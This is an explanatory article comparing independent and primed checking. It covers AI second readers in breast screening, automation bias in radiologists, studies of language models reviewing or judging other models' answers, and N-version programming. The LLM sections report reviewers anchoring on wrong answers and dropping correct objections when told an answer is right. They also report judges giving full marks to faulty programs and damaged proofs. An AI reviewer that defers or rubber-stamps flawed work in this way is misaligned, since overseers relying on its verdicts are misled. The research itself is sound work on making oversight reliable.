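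The developer sets a threshold for each centre that determines how often the AI flags a mammogram. Kelly and colleagues chose thresholds using older images, then ran the AI on new patients in London in 2023 and 2024 without using its results in their care. At one service it flagged 11.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. A newer type of X-ray machine was one likely cause of the AI's high rates. The team raised the thresholds after about two weeks, which lowered those rates to 6.7% and 10% respectively. If the AI had been in real use, arbitrators would have had to review the extra flags.

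### The 93 cancers that panels overruled

The other *Nature Cancer* study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), tested what arbitrators do with the AI's findings. It used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. One arm kept the decisions of the original two readers, and the other combined the original first reader's decision with the AI's. When a case met the centre's rule for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 decided it afresh. The group arbitrated 8,732 cases, and its decisions had no effect on the women's care.

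The AI arm was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse than the human arm by more than a preset margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two humans, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The number of ordinary human readings fell by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. The researchers estimated that total reading time would fall by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

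Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. The next table shows how many cancers at least one reader flagged and how many were still marked for recall after arbitration, both calculated from the published percentages.

| When the cancer was found | Total | Two humans: before and after arbitration | Human and AI: before and after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352, then 326 | 349, then 325 |
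| Between screenings | 136 | 21, then 8 | 44, then 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30, then 13 | 80, then 19 |

Before arbitration, the human and AI together had flagged 124 of the cancers that doctors diagnosed only later, compared with 51 for two humans. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21. Across both centres, panels overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged, 80 of whom were diagnosed between screenings or at the next one.

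Some of this may have been deference to human judgement. The panel could see which findings came from the AI, and had the first reader's opinion on paper beside them. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no score or reason. The two arbitrators had looked through the images before they saw the boxes, so they often had to change their minds to accept the AI's findings. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options.

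But the panels had good reason to be sceptical. They also overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer. Recalling both groups would have brought back about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, compared with about four in the study's ordinary recalls.

Many of the 93 correct flags were also correct only by luck. Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the women. In 36 of these cases the AI had not marked the cancer, so a panel that rejected the marked area was right about that area. In 20 the AI had marked the cancer but also other areas, and in four it had marked one cancer and missed another. In the remaining 24 it had marked only the cancer. The panels' rejections of these 24 are the hardest to excuse, although the experts knew where the tumour had later appeared and the panels did not.

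The panels could also see images from earlier screenings, which the AI did not analyse. About three-quarters of the 93 women had such images, compared with about half of all the arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying, so the panels may reasonably have dismissed a few slow-growing cancers.

Arbitration panels also rejected most human findings of this kind. Of the later-diagnosed cancers that readers had flagged, panels upheld 41% in the human arm (21 of 51) and 25% in the AI arm (31 of 124). The lower rate in the AI arm could reflect distrust of the AI, or the AI's extra findings could have been fainter or more often in the wrong place. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to hide the source of the marks from some of the panels.

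### A third look in Scotland

The GEMINI evaluation in north-east Scotland used AI in a different role in live screening. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran a commercial system called Mia alongside the normal double reading of mammograms from 10,889 women. Its results stayed hidden until the two human readers, and the arbitrators if needed, had finished. If the AI had flagged a woman they had not recalled, human readers reviewed her images again.

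They reviewed 1,345 women in this way, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers on top of the 106 normal screening had found. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration without the AI, so in those cases the late flag led readers to reverse a decision that colleagues had already discussed.

The extra review took no more than 30 seconds for 63% of the women, and readers found three of the cancers in these short reviews. Readers most often decided not to recall a woman because they saw no notable change from earlier images, which may also have misled the London panels. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women who were not recalled had cancer, because the follow-up for interval cancers is not complete.

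On its own, this extra review increased the readers' workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The most quotable result, a 10.4% rise in detection with up to 31% less work and no increase in recalls, comes partly from a simulation, in which the AI replaced the second human reader whenever it and the first reader both cleared the images. People may read differently when they know no colleague will check the images after them, and a simulation cannot show this. Some of the authors worked for the companies behind the system, although the team kept the analysis separate from the vendor.

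### Reading with the AI's answer on the screen

In all three studies, the first human reader decided without seeing the AI's result. A radiologist can instead see the AI's finding before deciding, a use that *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists separately from independent reading. The radiologist's reading is then a primed check of the AI.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on whether wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI but that the researchers had made up. The first ten made-up ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

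Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions help radiologists, so each gap overstates the harm that wrong suggestions do compared with reading alone. An AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also a poor one. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

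AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment that tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly cleared a mammogram with cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that the false all-clear affected more than their judgment of a suspicious area, since some of them apparently never examined it properly.

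Experience sometimes gives more protection. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small experiment with nine readers of brain scans, in which the AI marked harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when they saw its false marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

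Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, came closer to testing whether readers treat an AI's findings differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman they saw boxes drawn by either an AI or one of five human first readers. The boxes looked the same, and the researchers revealed their source in only half of the cases.

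After allowing for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first, mainly because the second readers rejected more of its false alarms. But the AI's false alarms may simply have been easier to recognise than the human readers'. The radiologists rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large, harmless calcium deposits and only 21% of those on benign lumps. They also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI and, judging by the published totals, none by a human. This lends some support to the idea that the London panels gave the AI's findings less weight.

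Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first readers' errors when they knew whether the boxes came from a person or the AI, and 13.6% when they did not. Labelling the source may therefore help, although hiding it would make a fairer experiment. Despite the extra scrutiny, final accuracy was lower when the first reader was the AI (80.8%) than when it was a human (85.0%), because the AI raised so many false alarms.

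The same study shows how much a second reader depends on the first reader's marks. When the first reader had correctly marked a cancer, the second reader missed it in 13 of 316 readings (4%). When the first reader had missed the cancer, the second reader also missed it in 32 of 52 readings (62%). Some of those cancers were hard for anyone to spot, but all the second readers were also looking at images that someone had already marked.

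### Sweden's randomised trial

Sweden's MASAI trial used AI both to support radiologists as they read mammograms and to decide which examinations got a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. About 106,000 women took part, and half of them had standard double reading without AI. For the others, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

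epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, and did not show that it prevents interval cancers, as AusDoc's headline implies. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work.

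MASAI did not test an AI that replaces the second reader and gives its own verdict, so it provides little evidence about how such an AI would work with an arbitration panel. It also cannot separate the effect of the AI's support from the effect of choosing which women got two readers. For example, a radiologist who knows that an examination scored 10 may search it more closely.

Most women in the AI group had only one human reader, who worked with the AI's assessment. If the AI had often wrongly cleared visible cancers and misled radiologists as badly as in the experiments, interval cancers should have risen, but the trial found no sign of that. This result is compatible with the experiments, because Dratsch and colleagues made almost a third of the later suggestions wrong. A radiologist who is easily misled by wrong suggestions can still do better with an AI that is seldom wrong.

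## One AI model reviewing another's answer

An AI model that receives another model's answer along with the question is doing a primed check, as is a radiologist who sees an AI's finding before deciding. Developers often arrange reviews this way. For example, one coding system checks another's changes, or a math-solving program passes its solution to a second model before releasing it.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, measured what such a review adds. They arranged 12 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, in 48 pairs. Both models in a pair answered every question alone. Each then reviewed the other's answers, giving 96 combinations of lead and reviewer. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning, and a computer program graded all the answers.

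The reviewer read the question and the lead's whole solution. The researchers said the solution might be right or wrong, and told the reviewer to keep a right answer and correct a wrong one. The reviewer's answer counted as the final one. It could therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas a fingerprint verifier can only confirm a match or object to it.

### Gain over the lead and gain over the stronger model

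Researchers usually judge a review by how much the final answers improve on the lead model's, but a review can do well on this measure even when asking the reviewer directly would have worked better. In one of the mathematics reviews, Llama-3.1-8B got about 41% of the questions right on its own. After Qwen3-8B reviewed its answers, 74% were right, but Qwen3-8B got almost 81% right working alone.

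When the stronger model reviews the weaker one, the gain over the lead has two parts:

gain over the lead = gap between the two models + gain over the stronger model.

For this pair, that is 33.2 = 39.6 + (−6.4) percentage points. The 39.6 points are ability the reviewer already had, which Zhang and Shrestha call capability transfer. Only a positive second term would show that the check achieved something neither model could achieve alone, and here it is negative. The table gives the results for all 96 combinations.

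| | Stronger model reviewed | Weaker model reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the lead | +7.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Average gain over the stronger model | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Combinations that clearly beat the stronger model | 1 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Final answer right when only the reviewer was right alone | 40% | 17% |
| Final answer right when only the lead was right alone | 76% | 85% |
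| Computing cost, relative to the stronger model alone | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |

Review beat the stronger model in only nine combinations. In seven of them, a weaker model reviewed a lead model that was at most 7 points better. But among the 26 combinations in which the weaker reviewer was within 8 points of the lead, review improved the lead's answers in seven and made them clearly worse in another seven.

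Among these close pairs, a weaker reviewer helped mainly when it left the lead's correct answers unchanged. When only the lead had been right, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time in the successful combinations and 72% of the time in the harmful ones. Successful and harmful reviewers used their own correct answers about equally often.

Zhang and Shrestha also cite a coding experiment with better-known systems, in which Claude's review raised Codex's success rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, although Claude alone reached 91.4%.

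### How a reviewer loses a right answer

One question in the experiment was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The numbers with exactly three divisors are the squares of primes. For example, the divisors of 25 are 1, 5 and 25. The square of 31 is 961, and the square of the next prime, 37, is above 1,000. The answer is therefore the number of primes from 2 to 31, which is 11.

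Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes less than 31, which stop at 29, and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, answered 11. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the list should include primes less than or equal to 31, but its own list also stopped at 29, and it answered 10.

This is anchoring, the pull of an answer already seen on a later judgement. It explains the 40% and 17% in the table, which cover questions that the reviewer could answer correctly and the lead could not. Review should have been most useful on these questions, but the reviewer usually failed to give the right answer when reviewing, and in more than half of those cases it gave the lead's wrong answer.

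Respect for a colleague cannot explain this, though it explained Wieners's review of the Mayfield print, because the reviewer saw only a "proposed solution" and was not told who had produced it. A second look alone doesn't explain it either. Zhang and Shrestha gave some reviewers their own earlier answers to review in place of the lead's. On the 468 mathematics questions that these reviewers had answered correctly and the lead had not, they kept the right answer 467 times after reading their own answers and 306 times after reading the lead's. On the 493 such questions in general knowledge, they kept it 449 and 218 times respectively.

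The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often reviewers left the lead's wrong answers wrong. When the stronger model reviewed, the lead was wrong on about half of the questions. The reviewer alone would have got 64% of these wrong too, since many were hard for both models. After reading the lead's answers, it left 77% of them wrong. For weaker reviewers, the rate rose from 81% to 93%. These figures include cases where the reviewer replaced one wrong answer with another. Reviewers would therefore have missed most of the errors that got through even without seeing the lead's work, and anchoring raised the miss rate by 12 to 14 percentage points.

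### Two reviewers with the same score

A model's score when answering alone is a poor guide to its value as a reviewer if reading the other model's answer changes what it does. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, report an example from 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right alone. When each reviewed the same answers from a third model, which had got 786 right, Haiku-4-5 finished with 762 right and GPT-5.4-mini with 813.

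Haiku-4-5 corrected slightly more of the lead's errors than GPT-5.4-mini did, 98 against 93, but it also changed more right answers into wrong ones, 122 against 66. A developer who counted only corrections would have chosen Haiku-4-5, even though it introduced more errors than it corrected. In the terms of the worked example at the start, the two reviewers missed similar shares of the errors and differed mostly in how much good work they rejected.

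The experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing an answer because the reviewers also read the lead's short justification for it. The questions came from a set selected to make models disagree.

Bui and Mai then compared two ways of choosing a reviewer for each of four leads. The first picked the model that scored best when answering alone, and the second picked the model that did best when reviewing answers. On new questions, 76.8% of answers were right with the first method and 79.7% with the second. Either method could also result in releasing the lead's answers without review, as the second did for two of the four leads.

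### Earlier scores and wrong labels

Sometimes the reviewer also sees an earlier verdict on the work, for instance when a system sends a rejected draft back for revision and keeps the old score in its records. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In some cases they added a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

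Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the note was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 0.71 points lower on average, and its share of passes dropped by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B marked only 0.03 points lower. Marks fell least for code review, by 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing. The experiment used only five texts of each kind and doesn't show why code review was different.

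In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, a note giving an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the model's mark about as much as a note giving 3.9. Apparently the presence of a failing verdict mattered more than its severity. But the note also contained the attempt number and the word "revision", so the score may not have caused the whole shift. The experiment did not include high earlier scores, so it does not show that a previous pass makes a model lenient.

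A second experiment by the same team is closer to an ordinary second check. It used messages from marketing campaigns that people had sorted into three categories, including prohibited content. An older AI system had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. It repeated the older system's mistake in 66% of cases without the label and 82% with it. As in the experiment by Zhang and Shrestha, most of the errors would have survived a check by a reviewer who had not seen the earlier result, and more would have survived if the reviewer had seen it.

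Warning the model to ignore the earlier verdict gave mixed results. When GPT-4.1 marked one summary repeatedly, the note lowered the score by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. The warning did help with the marketing messages. Among 219 messages that the older system had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. Developers who rely on a warning have to test it on their own task, but leaving the old verdict out of the request avoids the problem.

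### Committing to an answer first

In commit-first review, the reviewer must state its own answer before judging the lead's. Zhang and Shrestha tried this in four combinations by changing only the instructions, which told the reviewer to solve the question and write down its answer before reading the proposed solution. The text the reviewer received already contained both the question and the proposed solution.

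The change did not help. The reviewer kept 55% of the 421 right answers that it, but not the lead, had found when working alone, compared with 61% under the ordinary instructions. When it wrote down a right answer and the lead was wrong, it kept its answer in 143 of 144 cases. The losses came earlier, when the reviewer chose which answer to write down. In 479 cases it chose a different answer from the one it had given alone, and in 270 of these it chose the lead's. In mathematics, it often skipped this step. A language model processes the whole request, including the lead's answer, before it writes its first word, so it cannot look away from that answer as a nurse can look away from a colleague's calculation while working out a dose.

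The obvious fix is to ask the reviewer for its own answer in a separate request that contains only the question. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two with the highest automatic scores served as examples for the next round. Half of each score came from ordinary software tests and half from the opinion of Claude Opus 4.8. This is a harsher test than a normal review, because the selection favours any program the judge rates highly, including wrong ones. Gozel measured the programs' true quality with further tests that did not affect the selection.

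One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. The winning programs also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were wrong but scored well. The judge described the faulty line accurately and cited it as a reason for full marks.

Gozel then had Claude Opus 4.8 solve the task before it saw any program, and compared the programs with that solution. The number of wrong programs with high scores fell to zero in both runs. But on a second task, reading lengths of time written as text, the same arrangement raised the number of such programs from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other, because the judge's own solution accepted badly written entries that it should have rejected. In one of these runs, the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution,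 while their official score was almost perfect.

Committing first therefore protects the reviewer from the lead's mistakes but not from its own, and it can make the reviewer's mistake the standard the lead has to meet. As an easy precaution, Gozel suggests first having the reviewer solve some tasks with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the range-merging task in one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three, and when it was the judge, only 4 of 96 programs fooled it, even without committing first. Neither model solved the task on which the method backfired.

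These results come from four tasks, two of which were so easy that the programs were right from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. Still, the paper's survey of common software suggests that developers rarely use the method. None of the 24 relevant standard set-ups required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the lead's, and nine included instructions to work through the problem with the lead's answer already in view.

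Gozel reports that Chenyu Zhou found judges approved 71.9% of wrong answers with that kind of instruction and 1.2% when they committed to an answer first. Gozel says the judge in Zhou's method first receives the question alone, but Zhang and Shrestha describe a single request that already contains the lead's answer. Because the two papers disagree about the method, the low rate is weak evidence for either version.

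A reviewer that reached its verdict separately can still abandon it later. In another experiment, described more fully below, AI reviewers judged physics solutions and then learned the correct final answer. Some solutions had the right answer but a mistake in the reasoning. Reviewers that had spotted such a mistake withdrew some of their correct objections after seeing that the answer was right, at a rate 19 percentage points higher than when the researchers simply asked them to reconsider. The experiment included only 24 such solutions, but the result is a reason to record the first verdict before allowing any revision.

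### What to hide from the reviewer

To guard against anchoring, one might also hide the original work and give the reviewer only a neutral summary of the evidence. Singh (2026) tested a version of this in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared pairs of answers for which people had already stated a preference. In the "evidence lock", the model first listed the strengths and errors of both answers without choosing between them. In a separate request, it saw only this list and gave its verdict.

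Agreement with the human preferences fell by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 for GPT-5, compared with a single request that asked for the same kind of evidence but kept the answers in view. The models also changed their verdict more often when the two answers swapped places. They used more computing, with Claude writing more than twice as much text per verdict.

The loss probably occurred because the list left out important details and the model making the decision could not go back for them. Singh can't separate this from the effects of splitting the work into two requests, and the standard was human preference, which is not always a matter of right and wrong. But the list contained no verdict, so anchoring on an earlier conclusion cannot explain the loss. A reviewer needs the question and the source material, but should see the lead's conclusion and any earlier score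 or approval only after reaching a result. Blind verification of fingerprints follows the same rule.

### Choosing between two separate answers

The two models can also answer separately, with something else choosing between their answers. Zhang and Shrestha built a small statistical program that estimated which answer was more likely to be right from signs such as the length of each answer, the probability each model had assigned to its own words, and whether the two answers agreed.

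This selector was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the stronger model alone, 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model, and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one. It was not clearly worse than either kind of review for any of the 48 pairs. It also cost less than review, mainly because neither model had to read the other's solution. The saving nearly disappears if writing a word costs four times as much as reading one.

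The selector achieved about 15% of the possible gain. A perfect selector, which would pick the right answer whenever either model had one, would have scored 7.6 points higher than the stronger model. On programming questions, the selector's gain could have been due to chance. It also needed questions with known answers for training. Two independent answers are useful only if there is a reasonable way to choose between them. A simpler rule that needed no training, picking the answer whose model had assigned the higher probability to its own words, scored 3.7 points lower than the stronger model alone.

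A commercial judging model called JEV, which read both answers, gained 4.1 points. Asking the reviewer itself to choose worked less well. Zhang and Shrestha showed each reviewer its own earlier answer beside the lead's, without saying which was which. Where only the reviewer had been right, the final answer was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 42% after an ordinary review of the same questions. But where only the lead had been right, accuracy fell from 86% to between 53% and 60%, because the reviewer often went back to its own wrong answer. JEV may have done better partly because it had written neither answer, although it is also a different kind of system.

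A reviewer that chooses between two answers cannot help when both are wrong. Bui and Mai examined 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore, comparing the figure quoted in each report's text with the latest output of the calculation behind it. The two agreed in 43 reports, but only eight of the agreed figures were correct. Both usually came from the same calculation by the same model, so comparing them could reveal a copying error but not a wrong method. Models that never see each other's work can also make the same mistakes.

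### Longer reasoning and newer models

The main experiment by Zhang and Shrestha has two large limitations. All the questions had one right answer that a program could grade. The models were also small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and did not use extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long line of thought before answering. A model that reasons at length might check a solution instead of following it.

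The researchers tested this with Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics questions. Working alone, it got 482 right with reasoning on, up from 414 with reasoning off. When it reviewed another model's solution, its accuracy was still about 3 percentage points below its solo result, but how many of its own correct answers it kept depended on the lead, the model whose solution it reviewed. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B as lead, it kept 93% of the correct answers that only it had found, compared with 77% with reasoning off, and it seldom switched to Llama's answer. With the stronger Qwen3-32B as lead, it lost 21 of 64 such answers, switching to the lead's answer in 14 of those cases. The reviewer was not told which model had written the solution, so perhaps the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. When both lead and reviewer used extended reasoning, each got at least 96% of the questions right,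 which left too few errors to show what a review adds.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder problems. It collected 237 physics solutions written by three leading models of the time. Physicists and AI models helped to identify the first false step in each flawed solution. Eight models then reviewed the solutions without knowing the correct answers. One, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. The best reviewer, Claude Fable 5, objected to 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones. Qwen3-32B objected to 68% of the flawed solutions but passed only 38% of the sound ones. A capable reviewer can thus read the lead's whole argument and still add considerable assurance.

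That changed when the researchers gave reviewers solutions with a wrong final answer and told them the answer was known to be correct. They also reminded the reviewers that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Claude Fable 5 objected to 19% of these solutions, down from 83%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 27%, down from 84%. Working without a reference answer, the seven reviewers had found the exact false step in a total of 177 cases. After the false assurance, they passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

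When nobody had vouched for a solution, Claude Fable 5 was about 5.8 times as likely to approve a sound one as a wrong one (0.96/0.167). With the false assurance, this likelihood ratio could be no higher than about 1.2, even if the model approved every sound solution.

Conversely, when the researchers told reviewers that a sound solution had the wrong answer, the share of objections rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new objections, the reviewer claimed to have found a mistake in a particular step before the conclusion. A detailed objection therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer examined the argument independently.

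This test measures deference to a stated authority rather than ordinary review, because it is partly reasonable to believe someone who says an answer is known to be correct. But such assurances can be honestly mistaken. When Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the physics questions closely, they judged that the official answers to 16 were wrong or made no physical sense.

An AI reviewer can also miss bad reasoning when the final answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while leaving the answer unchanged. They removed an essential step, shuffled the steps, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted a fact from the question that the solution relied on. Nine reasoning models then graded the damaged solutions. Each could solve at least 94% of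 the original problems, yet GPT-5 gave full marks to 48% of the damaged solutions, and even the best grader, Claude Fable 5, did so for 17%.

Some of these cases are open to argument. In one, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a pompously worded solution to a problem about toy cars and trucks, and the researchers objected that it had credited the writer with an equation that was not there. But the solution stated the same condition in words, so a lenient teacher might also have given it full marks. People also found some faults hard to judge. In a test with easier problems, 195 adults recognised 75% of the damaged solutions overall, but did little better than chance when a step was missing.

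In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the faulty steps, which may be why they missed so many. Solving the problem first and then comparing answers is close to what commit-first review requires. If only the final answer matters, comparing answers is a sensible check. For a proof or a safety argument, the reviewer also has to judge each step, and a matching answer can make that harder.

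## Separate programs and separate AI models that make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer that has not seen the lead's answer can't be influenced by it, but the two models may still make the same mistake separately. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they had several people write the same program and expected the versions to fail on different inputs. Programs are useful for studying it because they can repeat a task a million times without fatigue and without access to each other's results.

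### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If there are only two versions and they disagree, there is no majority, but at least one is wrong. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turns the signals red.

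Engineers often predicted the reliability of such systems by assuming that the versions would fail independently. Under that assumption, two versions that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 would both fail on only 1 in a million.

The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read a set of radar points, worked out which of 15 conditions they met, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email, so that nobody could pick up hints in conversation.

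A program entered the experiment after passing 200 random tests. Each program got different tests, because a common set might have removed the same fault from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which an earlier project had tested on several million cases. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

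Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have coincided on about 127. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two tests.

When a program failed, another program chosen at random failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time, according to the published counts. That is roughly 36 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently, although a second program would still usually have been right. The rate varied widely between pairs. Program 20, written in California, failed every one of the 323 tests that program 8, written in Virginia, failed.

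*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.004% for three of the programs voting together, about 17 times better than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 0.0001%, more than 600 times better than a single program.

### Mistakes that programmers share

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Some of the unshared faults were slips, such as typing y[i] instead of y[j]. The shared faults were more often misunderstandings of geometry or computer arithmetic.

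Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact mathematics, because different angles between 0° and 180° have different cosines. But the cosine of a very small angle hardly changes as the angle grows. For example, the cosines of 0.1° and 0.2° differ by less than 0.000005, so a program that compares numbers to a limited precision may treat the angles as equal.

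Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° when the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

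Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations for the large share of common faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult. Alternatively, compilers and tests may remove one-off slips and leave the misunderstandings that many programmers share. They doubted that the specification caused the common faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

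Two programs can also fail on the same inputs because of different faults. Knight and Leveson found such failures, caused by mistakes in seemingly unrelated parts of the two programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines this further. Even if a reviewer compares two programs and finds no mistake in common, their failures may therefore not be independent.

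### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students, attacked the result. Knight and Leveson quote the criticisms at length and answer them.

The critics blamed a casual development process and said a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair, because the UCLA researchers may have chosen especially difficult inputs.

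The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs. The programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA team had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided. Further tests after acceptance found only five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that testing removes unshared mistakes first.

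The argument about scale is harder to settle. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and Knight and Leveson's was six. The critics said the shorter one left little room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer one left even less room because it dictated algorithms and data structures. Both experiments used students and short programs, so neither shows how often professional teams make the same mistakes in a large system.

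One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several programs produce similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no result has also failed. Who is right depends on what the second program is for. An aircraft in flight needs an output, so two programs that are wrong in different ways are of little use. But a reviewer meant to stop bad work succeeds if the two results differ, even when both are wrong. Knight and Leveson also repeated the vote for each output separately and got the same results. Since every output was true or false, this suggests that programs which failed together were usually wrong about the same things.

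The strongest support came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, according to Knight and Leveson, although three programs voting together failed about 30 times less often than one. Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the published paper, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

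Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say there is clear evidence that using separate versions of a program brings some gain over a single version, but no agreement on how much. They consider the assumption that the versions fail independently untenable.

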